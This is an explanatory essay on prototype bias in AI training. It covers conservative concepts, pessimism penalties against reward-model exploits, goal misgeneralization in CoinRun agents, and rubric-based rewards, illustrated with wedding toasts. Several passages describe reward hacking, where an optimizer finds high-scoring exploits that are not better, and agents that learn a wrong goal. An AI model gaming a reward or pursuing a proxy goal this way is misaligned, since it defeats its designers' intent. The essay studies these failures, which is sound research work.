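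In *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the former reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky uses numbers to illustrate the range of possible concepts. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" admits seven. Yudkowsky calls both conservative, but rules out "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" because it is just a list. If the person did mean all odd numbers, a conservative learner would never offer 21, although 21 is valid. The proposal accepts this prototype bias for the sake of safety.

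Yudkowsky's other example is a system that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. The new burrito may differ from the first five, but it must not contain botulinum toxin. If none of the examples was poisoned, the simplest rule that fits them need not exclude poison. Showing the system a burrito with botulinum, labeled as bad, may not teach it to avoid ricin. But none of the five good burritos contains any poison, so a system that stays close to them avoids poisons that nobody thought to list. It would also avoid a harmless filling that none of the five contained.

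Ordinary classifiers judge objects that people give them, so misjudging tiny screwdrivers matters little if hardly anyone submits one. A system that makes screwdrivers chooses the object itself, and if it searches millions of designs, wrongly accepting one may be enough to cause a failure. Taylor and colleagues point out that training data often contain few of the edge cases that such a search finds.

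A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital page suggested that the idea amounts to a simple classifier with a large penalty for false acceptances, perhaps 100 times the penalty for false rejections. But the penalty applies only to mistakes on training examples. If none of the 10,000 other objects resembles a tiny screwdriver, training won't penalize the classifier for accepting tiny screwdrivers, however large the penalty is.

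Christiano (2016) objected that the proposal conflates two problems. In the first, designers hope the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intend, and Christiano was pessimistic about this. In the second, a burrito is whatever a real checking process would accept, given enough time. A system that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then earn a high reward by making only those, without special training in conservatism. The proposal therefore matters most when designers have no such check and must rely on their examples.

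### When rejection pays

A learner can't distinguish good new ideas from exploits using typical examples alone. Five conventional toasts resemble neither a toast written as a weather forecast nor a page of repeated endearments that happens to score high. To tell the two apart, the learner needs other evidence, such as examples of bad toasts, general knowledge of what toasts are for, or a person's judgment.

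An unusual toast is also more suspicious the harder the system searched for it. Suppose that 2 percent of a system's toasts are good forecasts and one in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores everything else. The forecasts have the same average score and spread as ordinary toasts. If the system writes a single toast and it is unusual, the chance that it is an exploit is only 0.5 percent. If the system writes 100 toasts and returns the highest-scoring one, the chance that an unusual result is an exploit rises to 33 percent. With 10,000 toasts, it is 99 percent.

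Let p be the probability that an unusual outcome is an exploit. Accepting it has an expected cost of p × (cost of an exploit), and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of losing a valid novelty). Rejection is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a lost novelty / (cost of a lost novelty + cost of an exploit).

The costs in this table are only illustrative.

| Use | Cost of rejecting a valid novelty | Cost of accepting an exploit | Rejection pays if p is above |
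|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming, where the user wants new ideas | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| A draft toast that the user will read first | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A toast read aloud without checking | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| A burrito that someone will eat | 1 | 100 | 1% |

If the probabilities from the toast example held for all four uses, rejecting unusual outcomes wouldn't be worthwhile in any of them after a single attempt. After a search through 100 candidates, it would be worthwhile in the last two, and after 10,000, even in brainstorming. So the case for penalizing unusual outcomes is strong when a system searches through many candidates or an exploit is dangerous, but weak for someone who asks for a few draft toasts and reads them all.

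Researchers who work on reward models call a similar policy "pessimism." *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the reasoning: training can push a language model toward unfamiliar outputs that score highly without being better, so outputs should earn less when the reward model is uncertain about them. The policy is meant to prevent results like the stories that filled up with the word "galactic."

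In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty of this kind. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. They also trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of picks that were correct when the reward model chose from 512 answers.

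| Questions | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Picking the most familiar answer beat the reward model on all three sets. But these questions have one right answer, so users lose little if unusual solutions disappear. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, but that answer had also ignored the required format. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier, stricter method because it blocks better answers that are slightly unusual, but they don't report how many correct, unusual answers their own penalty rejects.

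A penalty for unusual outcomes can also have loopholes. Yudkowsky warns on the Arbital page that even a conservative concept may include some dangerous cases, and that a powerful enough search could find them.

### A wrong goal from uniform levels

Uniform training can also lead a system to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

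The reward was correct throughout, so the problem was what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end passable, to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It ran through the wall each of the 114 times it got there.

Penalizing atypical outcomes might not catch this error. Successful agents in training ended at the far right of the level, so a check that relied mainly on position would approve an agent that ended there without the coin and reject one that reached a coin halfway. A check that took the coin into account could do better, but training may not produce one. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the system that estimates future reward gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible.

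### Asking about unfamiliar outcomes

A system can ask a person about an unfamiliar outcome instead of rejecting it. Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. It decides a case only if all these rules give the same result, and otherwise asks. If one rule requires an anecdote and another requires only a short speech about the couple, they classify the forecast differently, so the learner asks.

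Each answer rules out at least one rule, so a learner with ten candidate rules needs at most nine questions. With many possible rules, the number of questions can become impractical. Suppose a typical toast has 20 features and any combination of them might be compulsory. If the learner sees toasts with exactly ten of the features and the person rejects every one, it may have to ask about all 184,756 possible combinations. The method also fails if the correct rule isn't among the candidates.

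In the burrito example, suppose that asking a quick question counts as a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the loss from rejecting a valid novelty. If the person always judges correctly, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.2 percent and 80 percent. If the person misses one exploit in 20 but never rejects a valid burrito, the upper limit drops to about 13 percent. Asking saves many good ideas only if people can reliably recognize exploits.

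The system also has to ask for help at the right time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent could request help from a second agent trained on randomly placed coins. Help improved its results. But when the agent asked based on uncertainty about its next move, it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Methods that looked for unusual images or internal states did only about as well as random requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent can't recognize a misplaced coin as unfamiliar.

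*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) penalizes each step that the expert controls and compares 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible.

Referring doubtful cases to another model is cheaper than asking people. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a reward model compare pairs of answers and sent the pairs least like its training data to a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On a standard test, referring 9.2 percent of the pairs raised accuracy from 87.3 to 89.2 percent, while referring the same number at random raised it to only 87.5 percent. Referring 42.5 percent raised it to 91.6 percent, close to the 92.3 percent DeepSeek-R1 achieved when it judged every pair. The test took 107 seconds with no referrals, 245 seconds with 9.2 percent referred,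 and 609 seconds with 42.5 percent referred. It didn't separate unusual good answers from other difficult cases, and the stronger model may also favor typical answers.

Sometimes asking a person one question is enough to identify the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues had an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. Their method then produced two candidate goals, in effect going right and getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of new levels, compared with 59.1 percent for a standard agent and 55.5 percent for one that kept moving right. An agent that pursued both goals without asking reached 65.4 percent. The method is proprietary and, like KWIK learning, works only if the right goal is among the candidates.

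### Looking for varied cases first

Designers can also add variety before training. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. The varied cases don't have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on the goal's usual location until the goal could appear across quite a large area.

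Rare cases can also have too little influence on training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents on three maze games in which a wrong goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is, worked in most levels. With standard training, agents learned the wrong goal unless levels where it failed made up at least about 1 percent of the total in one game and 10 percent in the other two.

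The researchers then tried methods that favor levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods show it more of those levels. In the corner game, all the methods worked even when only 1 percent of the original levels exposed the wrong goal. In a game with keys and chests, however, one method did worse than standard training. That method had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, which rarely scored well in the levels that mattered.

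Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels. A game can supply such a reward because the program stores the cheese's location. A designer with five sample toasts has no score known to be right for a toast written as a weather forecast, so a search for the toasts that the system handles worst could turn up exploits as well as good ideas. A person would have to judge the results, and would first have to recognize the forecast as a toast.

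## Whether written rules and rubrics avoid the bias

Prototype bias can affect how a learner applies a written rule, even though the rule provides no sample to copy. "A speech of under two minutes that honors the couple and gives the guests something to drink to" covers a wedding toast written as a weather forecast as well as one that tells an anecdote. But a person or a model still has to decide whether a particular toast honors the couple, and typical toasts can influence that decision even when the rule is exact.

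### Odd numbers and triangles

Whether a number is odd depends only on its last digit, so no odd number is more odd than another. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested whether people would still rate some members of such strictly defined categories as better examples than others. They repeated an experiment by Rosch, in which people rated examples from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) and gave an apple 1.3 and an olive 6.2 as examples of fruit. They used four everyday categories (fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles) and four strictly defined ones (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures). People gave graded ratings in all eight. For instance, they rated 8 a better even number than 34, and in a second experiment people confirmed that 8 is even faster than they confirmed that 34 is.

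In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. Laurence and Margolis (1999) report in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that everyone said a number is either even or not, yet they still tended to call 8 the better example. So a difference in typicality ratings can't show that one item belongs to a category more fully than another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that these ratings reveal little about a concept's structure. Laurence and Margolis think this may go too far, since people could have a prototype of an even number without believing that evenness comes in degrees.

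Someone who rates the forecast 3 out of 5 as a toast may, like these participants with 34, fully agree that it is a toast and only mean that it is a poor example of one. People are less likely to rate how good an example it is when they answer a yes-or-no question about each requirement, which is an argument for written criteria.

Yes-or-no questions don't remove the influence of typicality, though. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan reports that educated adults often said that scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, were not triangles. Some classified 798 as odd, perhaps because two of its three digits are. People made these errors even without time pressure and even when they could state the rule in full. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798, so the unanimity that Armstrong and colleagues found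 may not be general. Lupyan's explanation, given in UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013), is that thinking of triangles brings typical, equilateral ones to mind.

Wrongly rejecting a scalene triangle is better evidence of prototype bias than giving 34 a low rating as an example of an even number, because the person has treated a valid case as invalid. It also shows that a rule can fail even when it has no vague words.

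### Vehicles in the park

Most rules contain vague words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart used the example to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones.

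The core looks much like a list of typical vehicles. Rosch and Mervis also found cars at one end of their typicality ratings and skates near the other. So replacing examples with a rule does not necessarily get rid of them, because readers may supply their own when they interpret the rule's words. A strict reader could reject a sung toast because the rule for toasts uses the word "speech".

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his reply to Hart, Fuller (1958) imagined a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is one of the most typical vehicles, but the rule against vehicles was probably not meant to keep out a memorial. Fuller concluded that a rule's words alone could never settle a case. A horse, among the least typical vehicles in Rosch and Mervis's study, raises the opposite problem. If the rule exists to protect people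 on foot, there is more reason to keep out a galloping horse than a truck that can't move. A reader who goes by the typical meaning of "vehicle" would get both cases wrong.

### Teaching with words and with demonstrations

Even so, words can convey some goals that examples convey badly. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues followed up their game with colored shapes. In the first of two experiments, 208 pairs of people, each a teacher and a learner, played with eight kinds of object that differed in color, shape and fill. Each kind gained or lost the learner a point. The teacher could see what each kind was worth, and either sent messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say which kinds were good.

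Learners who received messages knew more, and their advantage was larger for more complex concepts. One message gave the rule "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". A teacher can state this goal in seven words, even though it has two dissimilar solutions, the kind that people misjudged when they learned from the imaginary painter's pictures.

Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles and concludes that all triangles, and only triangles, are good. This learner would leave the valuable squares behind, which is a prototype bias, and also pick up the worthless triangles. The tendency to simplify was only just significant (p = .045), so it is weaker evidence than the difference in what learners knew.

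The messages helped because teachers could name the features that mattered. In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, hiding those features made the messages much less effective but not the demonstrations, as it had in the 2020 study. A host who likes certain toasts without knowing why may likewise do better to show the toasts than to describe them.

### Grading with a rubric

Developers now use written criteria as rewards. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each request comes with a list of criteria, and a language model checks an answer against one criterion at a time. The reward is the weighted sum

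reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a comparison between two answers collapses all the criteria into one verdict, while a rubric preserves them. If the forecast scores badly, a developer can see which criterion was responsible. A reward model trained on preferences would give only the low score.

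Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, compared rubrics with ordinary answer checking by training a model that handles images and text. One version was rewarded for matching the known answer, and the other for meeting criteria that could also cover image details, reasoning steps and instructions. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were higher with rubrics for all three sets of training data: 77.7 versus 76.4, 78.1 versus 76.4, and 78.2 versus 77.4.

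*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports "small but consistent gains" from rubrics in medicine and science over a grader that scores each answer by comparing it with a reference. Rubrics also made graders better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and smaller graders improved most. These results are a good reason to use rubrics, but they are averages that would hardly change if a rubric marked down a few good answers for being unusual.

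How the criteria combine also matters for unusual answers. Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of zero, however well it does on the others. If "contains an anecdote" is an additional criterion, the forecast ranks lower, but if it is essential, the forecast is rejected.

The same method rescales scores within each group of attempts, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two essential criteria each require a piece of text, and a program measures how closely each attempt matches the reference. The scores run from 0.90 to 0.95, all well above the pass mark, and one attempt is the lowest on both criteria. Rescaling turns both of its scores into 0.5, which counts as partly meeting each criterion. Partly meeting two essential criteria also gives a reward of zero. This may be acceptable for copying text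 from a photograph, where every character matters, but it would be harsh for writing a toast, which can be good without matching the reference word for word.

### How typical answers get into a rubric

Language models often write the criteria, working from a sample answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so the quality of a rubric depended on the quality of its reference. Yu and colleagues had several models propose criteria from the request and any available references, then merged the proposals.

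Suppose a model drafts four equally weighted criteria from a single sample toast: it lasts under two minutes, it is about the couple, it contains an anecdote, and the guests can drink to it. The forecast lacks only the anecdote, so it scores 0.75. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training to the optimum would reduce its share from 2 percent to about 0.17 percent. If the anecdote were essential, the forecast would score zero and its share would fall to roughly one in a million. This would happen even if the grader applied every criterion perfectly, because the bias is in the rubric.

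A model could draft a better criterion from the same sample, such as "shows that the speaker knows the couple". Both the anecdote and a forecast that mentions the bride's kitchen meet it. The amount of harm a reference does therefore depends on whether the rubric describes what the sample achieved or how it did so. Asking several models for proposals may not help much if they all produce similar ideas about toasts, like the models that kept comparing time to a river.

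In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics written without reference answers agreed with human preferences less often than rubrics written with them. A reference can contain knowledge that the rubric writer lacks, especially in medicine. But if people prefer typical answers, a rubric that rewards typical answers will also match their preferences more often, so part of the difference could come from prototype bias.

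Developers can also train the rubric writer directly on preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes criteria, another uses them to judge pairs of answers, and both are rewarded when the verdict matches the human choice. Suppose raters choose an anecdote over an equally good forecast 60 percent of the time. A rubric that requires an anecdote will match the raters in 60 percent of these pairs, compared with half for a rubric that leaves the judge to pick at random, so training favors requiring an anecdote.

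*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for models that produce images and other media. The method keeps a rubric only if it supports the original preference. During training, the answer the judge prefers gets a fixed positive reward and the other gets a fixed negative reward. If these are +1 and −1, an anecdote that the rubric always favors scores 2 points above the forecast, whereas an ordinary reward model would have learned a gap of 0.4 points from the same raters. Turning a mild preference into a written requirement can therefore make the preference much stronger.

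*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the most literal case of a sample becoming a requirement. Its rubrics grade replies in supportive conversations by assigning weights to several dimensions of support. The rubric writer earns a reward if the dimension the preferred reply used most has the highest weight, and if no dimension the reply left out outweighs one it used.

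For example, the preferred reply to a grieving person might comfort them three times, ask one question and offer no practical help. The rubric must then not give practical help more weight than asking questions, even though another good reply might have offered to cook dinner. The rubric writer is given the conversation but not the preferred reply, so it can't copy a particular reply. It has to learn what preferred replies usually do in such conversations, which is close to learning the typical reply.

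### Explaining what a rule is for

Fuller's truck example suggests giving the grader a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Anthropic does something similar in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, which mostly explains principles and sets only a few absolute rules. People who write rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following rules rigidly can defeat their purpose. The company accepts, though, that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate.

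Anthropic is also concerned about what a model learns from a narrow rule. Its example is a model that must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Such a model might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

The host could explain that the toast should make the guests feel fond of the couple and give them a moment to drink together. A grader following this explanation would have no reason to require an anecdote. But it would also have more freedom to decide what counts as fondness, and could use it to favor familiar toasts, so the explanation protects the forecast only if the grader judges it by that purpose.

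### Four criteria against five samples

Suppose the host writes four criteria, all of them essential:

1. The toast lasts less than two minutes.
2. It is about this couple.
3. It wishes them well.
4. It gives the guests something to drink to.

Another host supplies five sample toasts from other weddings. All five contain an anecdote, praise and a raised glass, and the learner accepts any toast with all three. The table shows how both systems would handle five new toasts if they worked exactly as described.

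| Toast | Is it good? | Four criteria | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather forecast | Yes | Accepted | Rejected, no anecdote |
| A funny anecdote, praise and a raised glass, in two minutes and ten seconds | Yes | Rejected, too long | Accepted |
| "Ella and Tom are lovely people. To Ella and Tom!" | No, it would suit any couple | Accepted | Rejected, no anecdote |
| One of the samples, copied word for word | No, it is about other people | Rejected, wrong couple | Accepted |
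| A story about Tom's former girlfriend, then praise and a raised glass | No | Accepted | Accepted |

Only the samples lead to a prototype bias here. The criteria also reject a good toast, but that toast is conventional and runs ten seconds over a limit the host probably chose because it was a round number. The host can easily find and correct that error by reading the rule and changing it. The host who gave samples may never learn that the system favors toasts with an anecdote.

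The forecast is sure to pass only if the grader takes the criteria literally. A grader with a firm idea of how people wish a couple well might fail it on the third criterion, much as Lupyan's participants rejected scalene triangles.

Both systems accept the story about the former girlfriend, because neither the criteria nor the shared features exclude it. The host could add a fifth criterion against embarrassing the couple, and more as new problems appear. But each added criterion gives the grader another chance to misjudge an unusual toast. If the grader wrongly fails the forecast on each criterion 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will reject the toast 19 percent of the time with four essential criteria and 40 percent with ten.

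### Rules with deliberately unlike examples

A host can also provide both criteria and examples. The examples show how to read the criteria, which in turn identify the features of the examples that matter. However, the result still depends on which examples the host chooses. Earlier language models tended to follow the examples even when they also had a definition. Newer models may follow definitions better, but five conventional toasts could still lead a grader to read "wishes them well" as "tells an anecdote".

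One example that differs from the rest can prevent this. Suppose a learner initially assigns equal probability to anecdotes being compulsory and being optional, and a 90 percent chance that a toast will contain one even if they are optional. If it treats the samples as random draws, five toasts with anecdotes raise the probability that anecdotes are compulsory to 63 percent, and twenty raise it to 89 percent. A single valid toast without an anecdote reduces it to zero.

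Finding such a toast is the hard part, but the criteria can help. Cakmak and Thomaz advised their teachers to vary whatever doesn't matter. To do that, a host has to know what matters, and the four written criteria give at least a first answer. They don't require anecdotes or prose, so the host can try a toast in verse with no anecdotes and see whether it is still acceptable or whether a criterion is missing.

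Bad examples can rule out cases that the written rule allows. The story about the former girlfriend meets all four criteria, so the grader needs the bad label to know that it should be rejected. If the host gives only the rule and good examples, as three of the graspability teachers did, the grader has to guess about such cases.

The host doesn't have to think of every bad toast in advance, because criteria can be added during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares a model's answers as it trains and turns the differences into new criteria. The method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. If the system began to tell stories about former partners, these comparisons could produce a criterion against them. They could also produce "contains an anecdote" if the better toasts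 happened to have one, so it would be worth testing each new criterion on the forecast before adding it to the reward.
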